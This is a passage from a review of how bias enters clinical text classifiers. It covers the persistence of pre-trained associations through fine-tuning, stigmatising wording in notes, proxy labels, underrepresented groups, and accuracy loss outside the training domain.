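Continued pre-training can change every weight, so it may erase an association, leave it alone or create a new one. *Hurtful Words* reports a swing in SciBERT's gender associations after training on MIMIC notes, which shows that clinical notes can overwrite earlier associations. But SciBERT had no general text in its training, so this result is little evidence of what happens to associations learned from Wikipedia. Kim and colleagues compared BERT, which was trained on general text, with medical models derived from it. The predicted illnesses of the medical models varied less by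 gender and more by race than BERT's did. Associations with people's names may last longest, because MIMIC replaces names with placeholders and so gives the encoder almost no data that could correct them.

Soetan proposed another origin for the bias in the June 2026 audit of Bio_ClinicalBERT. The audit compared the model's word preferences with how often each word occurs in MIMIC-III notes about patients of each race. Soetan counted a contradiction when, for example, the model made "refused" less likely for Black patients than for white men but the notes used it more often for Black patients. Of 32 significant findings, 21 (66%) contradicted the notes, including 12 of 15 for Black patients. Soetan concluded that the model mostly generates its bias instead of inheriting it, and that rebalancing the training data is therefore unlikely to be enough.

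The figure of 32 is hard to reconcile with the 17 significant findings that the audit lists. It matches a count of 24 comparisons (eight words across three racial groups) plus the eight significant findings on words such as "requested". The breakdown by race also fits this count. But the 24 comparisons would then include words that never reached significance, such as "cooperative" and "compliance". Fourteen of the 24 contradicted the notes, and if each comparison were a coin toss, 14 or more would do so about 27% of the time.

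The contradiction rate is higher when only the 17 listed findings are counted. One of them compares white women with white men, which word rates by race cannot check. Of the other 16, 13 contradict the notes. But the rates are based on little text. Their spacing suggests samples of about 2,100 words for Asian patients, 2,400 for Hispanic patients and 13,000 for Black patients. One can estimate how many times each word occurred from these sizes.

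| Word and group | Findings | Model, compared with white men | Rate in the group's notes (white patients' notes) | Estimated mentions | Would one mention more or fewer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| agitated, Black men and women | 2 | lower | 4.62 (4.38) | 6 | yes |
| agitated, Hispanic men | 1 | higher | 4.17 (4.38) | 1 | yes |
| agitated, Asian men | 1 | higher | 0 (4.38) | 0 | yes |
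| agreed, Black men and women | 2 | lower | 5.38 (5.17) | 7 | yes |
| requested, Asian women | 1 | higher | 0 (4.49) | 0 | yes |
| requested, Black men and women | 2 | lower | 8.46 (4.49) | 11 | no |
| declined, Black men and women | 2 | lower | 8.46 (5.96) | 11 | no |
| refused, Black women | 1 | lower | 15.38 (7.75) | 20 | no |
| refused, Hispanic men | 1 | lower | 12.50 (7.75) | 3 | no |

Seven of the 13 contradictions would reverse if a single word were added or removed. The other six are more robust, and most of them concern how the model handles requests and refusals by Black patients.

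Soetan's baseline, a raw count over whole notes, would measure the wrong thing even with a large sample. Soetan took each patient's race from the hospital's admissions table, which the model never processed. In pre-training, the model could learn a link between race and "refused" only from passages that state or hint at the patient's race near such words. The relevant rate is therefore how often "refused" follows a phrase like "Black male patient". Soetan acknowledges that the baseline ignores context and that the inserted descriptions may be rare in real notes.

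The audit also didn't test BERT and BioBERT, the earlier models from which Bio_ClinicalBERT was built. An association that contradicts the hospital notes could be inherited from the books, Wikipedia articles or biomedical papers used to train them. *Benchmarking bias in embeddings of healthcare AI models* tested BERT and BioBERT for associations with gender and ethnicity, but it left out Bio_ClinicalBERT and used different words. Running Soetan's 98 sentences through all three models would take little compute, since it requires no training. If BERT already gives "requested" a lower probability for Black men, the association probably predates the biomedical and clinical training. If it appears only in Bio_ClinicalBERT, the hospital notes or the last round of training produced it.

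### Changing RoBERTa before fine-tuning

Steed and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether associations survive fine-tuning. They altered RoBERTa in several ways, fine-tuned each version on the same labelled data, and compared the resulting classifiers on two tasks, neither of them medical.

One task was to identify which of 28 occupations a person had, using a dataset of over 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. For each occupation, the researchers divided the classifier's recall on women's biographies (those originally written with "she") by its recall on men's. The ordinary classifier recognised male surgeons 1.3 times as often as female ones.

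The other task was to detect toxic comments among nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Here the measure was how often the classifier wrongly flagged harmless comments that mention one of 50 identity terms, such as "gay" or "Muslim", relative to its overall rate of false alarms. (The printed formula has the labels reversed and would measure missed toxic comments.)

The most drastic change was to skip pre-training and start from random weights. A milder one added random noise to the word vectors. In a third, the researchers debiased the vectors by finding the directions v that separate gendered words and subtracting each vector's component along them:

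h′ = h − γ Σⱼ ⟨h, vⱼ⟩ vⱼ

Setting γ to 1 removes the gender component, and the researchers tried values up to 50. They also changed the labelled data. The table gives the correlation between each altered classifier's biases and those of the ordinary one, across occupations or identity terms. A correlation of 1 means that the same groups fare relatively well or badly under both classifiers.

| Change | Biographies | Toxic comments |
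|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Uniform noise in the word vectors | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Gaussian noise in the word vectors | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Debiased word vectors (γ = 50) | 0.96 | not reported |
| Labelled data rebalanced by pronoun | 0.94 | not applicable |
| Identity terms removed from the labelled data | not applicable | 0.93 |
| Identity terms removed, and no pre-training | not applicable | 0.09 |

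For biographies, a network that had never processed any text before fine-tuning ended up with almost the same pattern of bias as RoBERTa. Debiasing the vectors left the gap for surgeons at 1.3. The sizes of the gaps also hardly changed, which correlation alone could not show, since it would stay at 1 if every gap halved.

The toxicity result is less clear. Adding noise or skipping pre-training modestly reduced the median bias but not the largest biases, such as the one against "gay". The classifier without pre-training was also much less accurate (67.4% compared with 94.3%), so the two are difficult to compare. The accuracy gap on biographies was smaller (80.4% compared with 86.3%).

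### How much the labelled data explain

In the unaltered model, bias before fine-tuning correlated with bias after it, at 0.43 for biographies and 0.59 for toxic comments. To find out why, Steed and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the finished classifier's bias from both the association in the pre-trained model and an imbalance in the labelled data. For biographies, the imbalance was the share of women in each occupation. For toxicity, it was the share of an identity term's mentions that were toxic.

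For biographies, the classifier's bias tracked the labelled data much more closely than it tracked the pre-trained model's bias. Across the pre-trained versions, a 10-point rise in the share of women in an occupation went with a 6.5% rise in the recall ratio. A 0.3 reduction in the pre-trained model's bias score went with a change of only 0.5%, in the opposite direction from the hypothesis's prediction. In the unaltered model, the association alone explained 3% of the variation in the classifier's bias, and adding the share of women raised that to 50%. These regressions look more precise than they are, because the 140 observations for that model come from 28 occupations.

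For toxicity, a 10-point rise in toxic mentions was associated with a 6.3% rise in false alarms, and a typical difference in the pre-trained model's negativity was associated with a 3.7% rise. Steed and colleagues conclude that the labelled data account for most of the link between bias before and after fine-tuning, but their table does not support this for toxicity. If the labelled data explained the link, adding them to the regression should shrink the estimated effect of the pre-trained association, but it only fell from 0.569 to 0.568. With an alternative measure of association, the effect shrank by about a quarter and was no longer statistically significant. The toxicity data are therefore consistent with a real, smaller effect of pre-training.

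When the researchers equalised the numbers of men's and women's biographies within each occupation, the pattern of bias stayed almost the same. Rebalancing should have helped if the labelled data were the main source of bias. The researchers point out that rebalancing changes how often groups appear but not the sentences in which they appear. Many words besides pronouns can indicate gender in a biography.

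The study's best evidence of inheritance came from removing every mention of identity terms from the toxicity data. The classifier could then learn nothing directly about the word "gay" from the labelled examples. The pre-trained model still showed nearly its original pattern of bias (0.93), while the model without pre-training showed an unrelated one (0.09). RoBERTa's classifier labelled a text containing only the word "gay" as toxic. The researchers suspect that it relied on how people use the word on the web.

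Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated much of this with BERT and got similar results, including the failure of rebalancing. They then used BERT's own vectors to find words close in meaning to "he" and "she", and deleted the top 75 from the biographies. This reduced the pre-trained classifier's bias for every occupation. So the labelled data did contain much of the problem, in words that counting pronouns misses. Clinical notes would be harder to clean this way, because many words that reveal a patient's sex, such as "pregnant" or "prostate", are also medical evidence.

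### When mitigation carried over

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, also started from RoBERTa but reached a more hopeful conclusion. They fine-tuned it on one labelled task while penalising biased behaviour, discarded the classification layer, and fine-tuned the encoder again on new data with no further correction. For hate speech, the penalty applied to group terms such as "Muslim":

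loss = classification error + α Σ φ(w)²

Here φ(w) is how much the prediction changes when the word w is deleted, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The training therefore taught the whole encoder to classify posts without relying on those words.

The researchers then tested the final classifiers on about 77,000 template sentences that mention various groups. The score below adds up how far each group's false alarm rate is from the overall rate, so lower is better. The posts came from Gab, a social network, and Stormfront, a white supremacist forum.

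| Training before the final fine-tuning | One half of Gab to the other | Stormfront to Gab | Gab to Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5 | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| Earlier task, no mitigation | 17.7 | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| Earlier task, with mitigation | 10.0 | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| None, but mitigation in the final step | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

Mitigation clearly carried over within one dataset, but most of the improvement between datasets came from the extra labelled training alone. The further drop from 14.0 to 12.2 is smaller than the variation between runs (a standard deviation of 3.3 for the mitigated model), and the drop from 8.3 to 6.9 is similarly uncertain. Correcting the bias during the final fine-tuning worked best in all three cases.

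Other tasks gave mixed results. Mitigation on one set of tweets raised accuracy on harmless tweets in African American English from 79.0% to 81.2% after the model was fine-tuned on another set. But on a task of working out whom a pronoun refers to, the gender gap was 8.0 points with direct fine-tuning. Training on another task first widened the gap to 10.5 points, and adding mitigation to that earlier training reduced it only to 9.3.

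These findings conflict less with those of Steed and colleagues than the two titles suggest. Steed's team edited word vectors before the model was trained on any labels. Jin's team used labels to change how the entire encoder handles group terms, then fine-tuned it on a similar task. The encoder carried over a way of classifying that it had learned in the earlier round of fine-tuning. Jin's team also found that the mitigated encoder relied little on group terms at the start of the new task, and that the new training put little pressure on it to change.

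The closest medical evidence suggests the opposite. In *Transferring Fairness using Multi-Task Learning with Limited Demographic Information*, Aguirre and Dredze (2023) fine-tuned SciBERT on MIMIC-III notes to predict death in hospital and 28 diagnosis labels. They penalised gender differences in recall and specificity on one task and checked whether the other became fairer. Their measure, ε, is zero when men and women have equal rates. At 0.25, one rate can be up to e^0.25 = 1.28 times the other.

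Training both tasks together with the penalty on predicting death lowered ε for the diagnoses from 0.28 to 0.21, while joint training without the penalty lowered it only to 0.27. Putting the penalty on the diagnoses instead gave no similar benefit, since ε for predicting death fell from 0.25 to 0.19 with the penalty and to 0.17 without it. When the researchers trained the tasks one after the other, as a hospital would if it downloaded a corrected encoder, they no longer saw fairness carry over.

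### Cues that the new labels never correct

Work on image classifiers helps to explain when bias persists. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, begin with a simple linear classifier. It multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds up the products and turns the sum into a probability p. For an example with features x and label y (0 or 1), each training step changes the weights in proportion to

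(p − y) x

If a feature is zero in every new example, this expression is zero for its weight, and the weight never changes.

Suppose a text classifier starts with a weight of 0.8 for "chest pain" and −0.5 for "homeless", and a hospital fine-tunes it on notes that never contain the word "homeless". The weight for "chest pain" may rise to 1.4, but the weight for "homeless" stays at −0.5. If a later note would otherwise get an estimated risk of 50%, the word "homeless" lowers it to 38%. Accuracy tests on the hospital's own notes would not have exposed this, because the word never occurs in them. A transformer is more complicated because fine-tuning also changes the layers above the word vectors, and every word passes through those layers. Training on notes that lack a word may therefore weaken an old association with it by accident, but gives no direct signal to correct it.

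Salman and colleagues tested whether bias carries over by adding a small yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a large image collection. After pre-training a network on these pictures, they fine-tuned it on other image tasks that had no yellow squares. Adding the square to a new picture still caused errors. The effect was strong when they froze all layers but the last, and weaker when they trained the whole network. Several other network designs were less affected under full training.

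They next put the square on random pictures in the new training set, so that the square predicted nothing. Some of the bias remained with frozen layers, but full fine-tuning removed it.

The results were similar for more natural biases. In one experiment, the pre-training pictures often showed dogs with people, but never cats with people. The classifier was then fine-tuned on 485 pictures each of cats and dogs, without any people. It remained highly sensitive to the presence of a person, even after full fine-tuning. In another experiment, a network learned to associate men with old faces and women with young ones, and was then trained only on women, half of them young and half old. It still tended to classify men as old. Large amounts of new data did not always help. Standard ImageNet networks remained sensitive to chain-link patterns after full fine-tuning on the 50,000 training pictures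 of CIFAR-10, which has no fence category. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch were not sensitive to these patterns.

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, studied the more common case in which the new data contain the relevant cue. They pre-trained one image network to tell men from women, and other networks on more neutral tasks, then fine-tuned all layers on 1,024 celebrity photographs to recognise 11 attributes. For seven attributes, the gender-trained network was no more biased than the most biased of the neutral ones. For the other four (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes), it was more biased than any of them.

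Bias was more likely to transfer when an attribute correlated strongly with gender in the new data and was harder to see than gender. With enough new examples, the difference between the two kinds of pre-training disappeared, at about 512 photographs for earrings and about 4,096 for eye bags. Raising one proportion in the new data from 20% to 30% also cut the bias almost in half without reducing accuracy.

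Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman's team found more persistent bias because they froze layers. This explanation fits the experiments in which the new data were balanced. But freezing cannot explain the results for the pictures without people or the chain-link patterns, where the new data contained no information about the cue and bias survived full fine-tuning.

### Which conditions apply to clinical classifiers

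These experiments suggest that pre-trained bias is most likely to survive when developers freeze the encoder, when they have few labelled examples, or when a group rarely appears in those examples. Steed and colleagues mostly tested the opposite conditions. They trained all the weights on about 320,000 biographies that included many men and women. Their null result for biographies therefore applies better to a large clinical project like NYUTron, which had 392,336 labelled notes, than to a specialty clinic with several hundred.

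However, freezing the encoder does not reliably preserve a correction. Jin and colleagues froze their mitigated encoders in three transfers between datasets. Bias fell further in one case and rose in the other two, and performance dropped in all three. They suggest that a frozen encoder limits what the classifier can learn and pushes it towards crude cues.

In medicine, biases about rare groups seem the most likely to pass from pre-training into the classifier. Gender appears in nearly every clinical note, so training on labelled notes has many chances to overwrite a gender association, for better or worse. There are far fewer chances for a particular nationality, religion or gender identity, which a hospital's labelled notes may almost never mention. Nobody can measure a performance gap reliably on a handful of people, such as the seven transgender patients in van Aken and colleagues' training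 data, so the practical approach is a counterfactual test that inserts the missing terms.

The numbers from image experiments should not be assumed to hold for text. It is unknown whether 4,096 labelled notes would be enough to overwrite a gender association in Bio_ClinicalBERT.

### From a changed prediction to a patient

Associations that survive from pre-training matter to patients only if they change a prediction that somebody acts on. Counterfactual tests show that classifiers sometimes change their answers when only the patient's group changes. In *Large language models to identify social determinants of health*, describing patients as Hispanic or Black changed the answers most often, although the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Such tests do not show where a fine-tuned classifier learned this sensitivity, which could have come from the general model,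 the hospital notes or the labels.

Among medical studies, *Hurtful Words* comes closest to tracing bias to its source, because it compares an ordinary encoder with a gender-debiased one on the same 57 tasks. The study kept both encoders frozen, which should have favoured inheritance, yet most of the gaps remained after debiasing. This counts somewhat against inheritance. But debiasing had left most of the information about gender in place, so the two encoders differed little in what the test was meant to vary.

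Comparing encoders on one task gives another partial answer. *Examining Imbalance Effects on Performance and Demographic Fairness of Clinical Language Models* (2024) reports results by patient group for GatorTron, Clinical BERT and Clinical Longformer. Clinical BERT and Clinical Longformer shared the same lowest-recall group (18.3% and 36.5%) and the same highest-recall group (50.8% and 70.6%). Clinical Longformer was far better overall, but the gap between its best and worst groups was about the same. The task and its data may cause most of the gap, or both encoders may have inherited similar biases. The results cannot distinguish between these explanations because the study did not measure or vary the encoders' associations.

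*Bias after Prompting* (2025) concludes that earlier research had not shown significant transfer of bias through fine-tuning, but the paper itself reports transfer when people prompt a model instead. Research on clinical classifiers lacks a study that traces a known association from the pre-trained model to a changed prediction on a patient's note.

### An experiment that would settle it

Such a study would fine-tune several parent models on the same clinical task, with the parents differing only in their biases. Researchers could start from one general encoder and continue its pre-training on three versions of the same hospital notes. The first version would be unchanged. In the second, they would swap the gender words in half the notes, chosen at random, to weaken any link between gender and disease. In the third, they would swap words selectively to strengthen those links. A fourth parent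 would start from random weights. Before fine-tuning, the team would use at least two measures to confirm that the parents' associations differ, and would check that the parents are otherwise about equally good at predicting clinical text. The random parent would fail the second check and serve only to show what a classifier can learn from the labels alone.

The researchers would then fine-tune each parent on, say, 500, 5,000 and 50,000 labelled notes, once at each size with the encoder frozen and once with all weights free. To test for uncorrected cues, they would remove all mentions of one group from the labelled notes but keep them in the test notes. They would measure recall gaps between groups of real patients, and how much each prediction shifts when only the group words are changed.

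A simple transfer rate would summarise the result for two parents, A and B:

T = (d_A − d_B) / (u_A − u_B)

Here u is the difference between a parent's male and female association scores for a condition, and d is the average change in the classifier's log-odds (the logarithm of p / (1 − p)) when a note's gender words switch from female to male. Suppose u is 1.2 for one parent and 0.2 for the other, and d is 0.15 and 0.10 for their classifiers. Then T is 0.05, so only a twentieth of the difference between the parents reached the classifiers. The change of about 0.10 that both classifiers show would have to come from the labels or from something else the parents share.

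If T stayed near zero even with 500 labels and a frozen encoder, hospitals could largely ignore association scores when choosing an encoder. If T were high with 500 labels and fell towards zero at 50,000, how much the choice matters would depend on the size of the labelled set. If T were high only for the group missing from the labelled notes, that would suggest adding examples of that group.

Four parent models, three sizes of labelled set, two training methods and ten repeats make 240 runs. Steed and colleagues needed four to six hours per run on a single graphics card, so the fine-tuning would take at most 1,440 card-hours at that rate. A university group with access to MIMIC could easily manage this and the continued pre-training of three parent models.

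## Bias that comes from clinical notes and labels

A classifier could treat groups of patients unequally even if its encoder held no social associations. Fine-tuning uses notes written by clinicians and labels that usually come from billing, treatment or cost records. Clinicians may describe some groups differently, the labels may be wrong more often for some groups, and some groups may have very few examples. The biography experiments by Steed and colleagues suggest that these sources of bias deserve at least as much attention as inherited associations.

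### How clinicians describe different patients

Stigmatising language is wording that presents a patient as dishonest, difficult or to blame for being ill. A clinician might write that a patient "insists" the pain is severe, or describe a patient who could not get to the pharmacy as "noncompliant". Researchers have counted such wording in several US health systems, using a different definition each time.

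*Negative Patient Descriptors* (Sun, Oliwa and colleagues, 2022) searched notes from a Chicago hospital for 15 descriptors, including "agitated" and "refuse". *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* (Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou, 2022) took its words from published advice on writing about diabetes, addiction and pain. *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility* (Beach, Harrigian and colleagues, 2025) used a fine-tuned clinical BERT to find only words about credibility, such as "claims" and "poor historian" (a patient who gives an unreliable account). *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes* (Hulchafo, Scroggins and colleagues, 2025) used the broadest definition of stigmatizing language, which includes mentions of drug use and unemployment.

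The comparisons below adjust for other differences between patients, such as age.

| Study | Text | Overall rate | Black patients compared with white patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beach and colleagues | 13.1 million notes | 0.82% of notes | 1.29 times the odds |
| Himmelstein and colleagues | 48,651 admission notes | 2.5% of notes | 0.67 points higher |
| Sun and colleagues | 40,113 history and physical notes | 8.2% of patients | 2.54 times the odds |
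| Hulchafo and colleagues | 206,248 notes on birth admissions | 49.3% of patients | 1.22 times the odds |

All four studies found more of this language in notes about Black patients. The overall rates differ widely, mainly because the studies define the language differently and two of them counted patients instead of notes. *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt* (2024) found doubtful language in most of 54,936 admission notes, but it treats even traditional phrases such as "patient denies" as possible signs of doubt. Himmelstein and colleagues' figure of 2.5% (1,197 notes) is also hard to interpret, because their printed word list includes "failure", which appeared 25,899 times. They must have used a narrower rule to count notes.

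The pattern varies among minority groups and isn't always unfavourable to them. Beach and colleagues found fewer words of doubt in notes about Asian patients than in notes about white patients, and no overall difference for Hispanic patients. Hulchafo and colleagues found that notes about Black patients contained more positive language as well as more stigmatising language.

The use of negative descriptors also varies with diagnosis. *Negative Descriptors of Patients With Sickle Cell Disease* (Wesevich, Vangelatos and colleagues, 2026) used the same Chicago records and found negative descriptors in 15% of notes about people with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes severe pain. The rate was 14% for people with opioid use disorder, 7% for Black patients without sickle cell disease, and 3% for non-Black patients with none of the conditions studied. An audit that compares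 only racial groups would miss much of this variation.

Such wording can affect a classifier's output because it often predicts something real. Patients whom clinicians call noncompliant may well return to hospital more often, so fine-tuning gives the word a positive weight. If clinicians use the word more readily for Black patients, two people who missed the same number of doses will get different scores. Copying makes this worse because one clinician's irritated wording can stay in a patient's notes for years. Sun and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians had typed only 18% of the text in inpatient progress notes and had imported most of the rest from earlier documents.

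Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, tested the effect of wording directly, though on large prompted models instead of fine-tuned classifiers. They wrote neutral case descriptions for four conditions and replaced up to 21 phrases with stigmatising ones. All nine models tended to choose less intensive care, and one stigmatising sentence was enough to shift decisions. The wording had a much larger effect than the patient's stated race, gender or age. Some replacements also removed information. One neutral version gives a patient's yearly number of pain crises, while the stigmatising version mentions only narcotic dependence and frequent emergency visits. Part of the effect may therefore come from the missing facts, but a counterfactual test of race or gender still cannot detect a reaction to words like "noncompliant".

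### Recovering race from redacted notes

If clinicians write differently about different groups, a classifier may be able to infer a patient's group even when the note doesn't state it. Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, tested this on nurses' notes from MIMIC-III and Columbia University Medical Center. They deleted "Black", "African-American", "Caucasian" and similar words and, in the Columbia notes, place names that hinted at race. They then trained models to tell Black patients from white patients. The best model, which used only counts of individual words, reached an AUC of 83% on the MIMIC notes and 78% on the Columbia notes.

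Some of the clues to race were medical, such as "sickle" and the abbreviation for hypertension, and others were social. At Columbia, "Bible" pointed to Black patients and "kosher" to white ones. In MIMIC, nurses mentioned a husband in the notes of 64% of married white women but only 50% of married Black women. The words that most strongly indicated a white patient in MIMIC were "reddened" and "ecchymotic" (bruised), which describe signs that nurses should record for everyone. Adam and colleagues suggest that nurses may be missing these signs on darker skin, though the notes alone cannot prove it.

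Deleting the 25 most predictive words for each race lowered the AUC for predicting race on MIMIC only from 83% to 73%. The information is spread across many words, so deleting enough of them to hide a patient's race would also remove more medical content. Gender raises the same problem. *Algorithmic Fairness in Clinical Natural Language Processing* (Anadria, Giachanou and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to delete the most gendered words from notes, which also removed "prostate", "hysterectomy" and "osteoporosis".

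Adam and colleagues also asked 42 physicians to guess patients' race from ten redacted notes. The physicians were right 54% of the time, and the researchers concluded that people cannot detect what the models detect. The comparison was unfair, partly because the researchers had picked four notes that their model classified correctly, four that it misclassified and two for which its prediction was uncertain. The model itself would therefore have scored about 50%. The best models also used all of a patient's notes together, an average of 24 per patient in MIMIC, while the physicians saw one note at a time.

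### Labels that are wrong more often for some groups

*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022), which covers hospital readmission models, defines label bias as the use of a biased stand-in for the outcome that developers want to predict. The best-known case comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which studied a commercial program that used insurance claims, rather than text, to choose patients for extra care. The program was supposed to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted their future costs.

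Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. Black patients averaged 1.90 active chronic illnesses and $8,442 in costs, while white patients averaged 1.20 illnesses and $7,540. This is about $4,400 per illness for Black patients and $6,300 for white patients, a difference the researchers attribute to unequal access to care. A model that predicts cost will therefore score a Black patient lower than an equally ill white patient. At the 97th percentile of risk, where the health system enrolled patients automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. The researchers calculated that correcting this disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

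The remedy was to change the label. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) found a large difference between the data on Black and white high-risk patients when the label was total cost. The difference was no longer significant when the label was the number of active chronic conditions, although differences remained among lower-risk patients.

Text classifiers often learn from similar proxies for what they are meant to predict. A billing code shows only that someone diagnosed a condition and billed for it. A readmission label from one hospital's records misses patients who went to a different hospital. Adam and colleagues found more discussion of anxiety in white patients' notes and cite research suggesting that clinicians underdiagnose it in Black patients. When a clinician misses a condition, it may be absent from both the note and the label,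 in which case a model trained on them can't learn that the patient had it.

An invented dataset shows how a neutral classifier learns a group difference from labels. Suppose 100 patients in group A and 100 in group B have heart failure, and all their notes mention breathlessness. Billing staff code the condition for 90 patients in group A but only 60 in group B. The word "church" is unrelated to the illness but appears in 20% of group A's notes and 80% of group B's.

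| Breathless patients | Group A: coded / ill | Group B: coded / ill | Share coded |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Church" in the note | 18 / 20 | 48 / 80 | 66% |
| No "church" in the note | 72 / 80 | 12 / 20 | 84% |
| All | 90 / 100 | 60 / 100 | 75% |

No note states the patient's group, and the classifier starts with a weight of zero for "church". To fit the labels, it must learn a weight of about −1 on the log-odds scale, so that it predicts 66% for breathless patients whose notes contain the word and 84% for the rest. The average prediction is then 80% for group A and 70% for group B, although all 200 patients have the disease. At a threshold of 75%, the classifier flags 80 patients in group A and 20 in group B.

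Checking the predictions against the same billing codes would suggest the opposite bias. Staff coded 60% of the ill patients in group B, but the classifier's average prediction for them is 70%, so it appears to overestimate their risk.

Adam and colleagues ran a similar simulation on real notes from 2,014 Black and 2,014 white adults in MIMIC. They gave a random half of the patients an imaginary condition and assigned treatment to white patients more often than to Black patients with the same condition. A classifier trained on the redacted notes then recommended treatment less often for Black patients. A treatment gap of 10 points in the training data produced a gap of about 3 points in the recommendations, and a gap of 30 points produced one of almost 10. The classifier was a logistic regression on word counts with no pre-training, so it cannot have inherited this bias from a pretrained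 model.

### Groups with few examples

Errors are rarely measured for the patient groups that give a classifier the fewest examples to learn from. In the data that Adam and colleagues studied, about 10% of patients in MIMIC and about 20% at Columbia were Black. They left out all other racial groups because the numbers were too small. Hulchafo and colleagues excluded American Indian and multiracial patients for the same reason. Anadria and colleagues reviewed 24 studies of fairness in clinical text models and found that all the hospitals were in the US and that few studies looked at groups defined by anything other than gender, race or age.

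Training minimises the total error over all labelled notes, so a small group has little influence on what the classifier learns. Suppose a hospital labels 950 notes from group A and 50 from group B, each from a different patient. The phrase "tired all the time" appears in 100 of group A's notes and 10 of group B's. Of these patients, 10 in group A and eight in group B have heart failure. A classifier that cannot tell the groups apart will learn a risk of 18 / 110, or 16%, for every patient whose note contains the phrase. At a threshold of 50%, it will miss all eight patients in group B, but those misses lower its overall accuracy by less than one percentage point.

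Collecting more notes from group B would help in this case. It would not correct the billing codes in the heart failure example, where the classifier would only learn the faulty pattern more precisely from more data. The anxiety classifiers built by Ive and colleagues also showed that scarce data is not always the cause of a gap.

### What this means for repairing the encoder

Debiasing the pre-trained model cannot fix any of these problems by itself. A useful encoder has to represent words like "church", "husband" and "bruising", and fine-tuning determines how much each of them counts towards a label. In the invented dataset, the encoder treats "church" as neutral, but the classifier still learns to lower a patient's predicted risk because of it.

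*Leveraging Temporal Trends for Training Contextual Word Embeddings to Address Bias* describes an encoder trained to make up for the low numbers of women in older clinical trials. The AUC for predicting readmission to intensive care rose from 62% to 64% for women and from 64% to 66% for men, so the gap between them stayed at two points.

### When a classifier needs to know the group

Removing group information can also harm patients, because the same words in a record may mean different things for different people. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) used survey data to predict which of 77,836 adults in the southeastern US would develop colorectal cancer within ten years. A reported family history of the disease raised the odds of cancer by 74% among white participants but made no difference among Black participants.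 Black participants also reported such a history less often (5.9% versus 8.4%), despite having slightly higher cancer rates. The likely reason is that their family histories were less complete.

A model without race as an input treated "no family history" as equally reassuring for everyone, so it underestimated the risk for Black participants. The sample was 69.1% Black. Adding race raised the Black share of the half of participants with the highest predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%, so more Black participants would have qualified for screening. AUC for Black participants rose only from 60.8% to 61.1%, so a hospital that looked only at AUC would have seen little reason to include race. Clinical notes have the same weakness, since "no family history of cancer" may mean that nobody asked.

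This is a strong argument against removing group information by default, but it depends on a trustworthy label. Zink and colleagues took their cancer cases from registries, death records and follow-up surveys, and found similar results when they defined the outcome in other ways. They warn that adjusting for race may not help when the label is biased. In the heart failure example, adjusting for group would do harm, because a classifier given each patient's group could match the billing codes exactly, predicting 90% for group A and 60% for group B. The gap between equally ill patients would then grow from 11 points to 30.

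## Why accuracy falls outside the training domain

A classifier with sound labels and equal results for every patient group can still fail on notes from outside its training domain. The training domain is the sites, specialties, note types, patients and period that supplied the classifier's labelled examples, and notes that differ from these are called out-of-domain data. Researchers measure how well a finished classifier handles such notes through external validation, which tests it on data from a place or population not used to build it. Some classifiers lose nothing in these tests, while others lose almost a third of their score.

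### Three kinds of change

Let x be the text of a note and y its correct label. Two hospitals can differ in three ways.

| Change | What differs | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording and format | p(x), the mix of texts | p(y given x), the right label for a given text | One hospital writes "SOB", another "dyspnoea" |
| Frequency of conditions | p(y), the mix of labels | p(x given y), how clinicians describe a given condition | A specialist clinic sees ten times as many cases as a general one |
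| Meaning | p(y given x), the right label for a given text | Often the words themselves | "Difficult" describes a birth in one department and a patient in another |

Statisticians call these covariate shift, label shift and concept shift.

A classifier only approximates the link between text and label, and the approximation is best for texts like those in its training set. Accuracy can therefore fall when the wording changes, even though the right label for each text stays the same. Format can matter as much as vocabulary. If another hospital's template opened with a long medication list, for example, NYUTron's 512-token limit might keep the diagnosis from reaching the encoder.

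A change in meaning is harder to fix. If the correct label for the same sentence is different at the new hospital, training on more notes from the old hospital will only reinforce the old label, so someone has to label notes from the new one.

### How rarity turns good flags into false alarms

A change in how often each kind of patient appears can greatly worsen a classifier's results, even if it handles each kind as well as before. Suppose a classifier with recall and specificity of 0.90 is run on 1,000 patients at each of two clinics.

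| | 20% have the condition | 2% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 200 | 20 |
| Flagged correctly | 180 | 18 |
| Patients without it | 800 | 980 |
| Flagged wrongly | 80 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 180 / 260 = 69% | 18 / 116 = 16% |

Most flags are right at the first clinic, but five out of six are false alarms at the second. Plain accuracy is 90% at both, and AUC would not change either, so reporting only those two figures would hide the problem.

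The probabilities also go wrong. If the classifier's probabilities were correct at the first clinic, the correct ones at the second follow from

new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds)

The prevalence odds fall from 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25 to 0.02 / 0.98 = 0.020, so every patient's odds shrink to about 8% of their former value. A patient with a stated risk of 69% has an actual risk of about 16%. A hospital that knows its own prevalence can make this correction without retraining.

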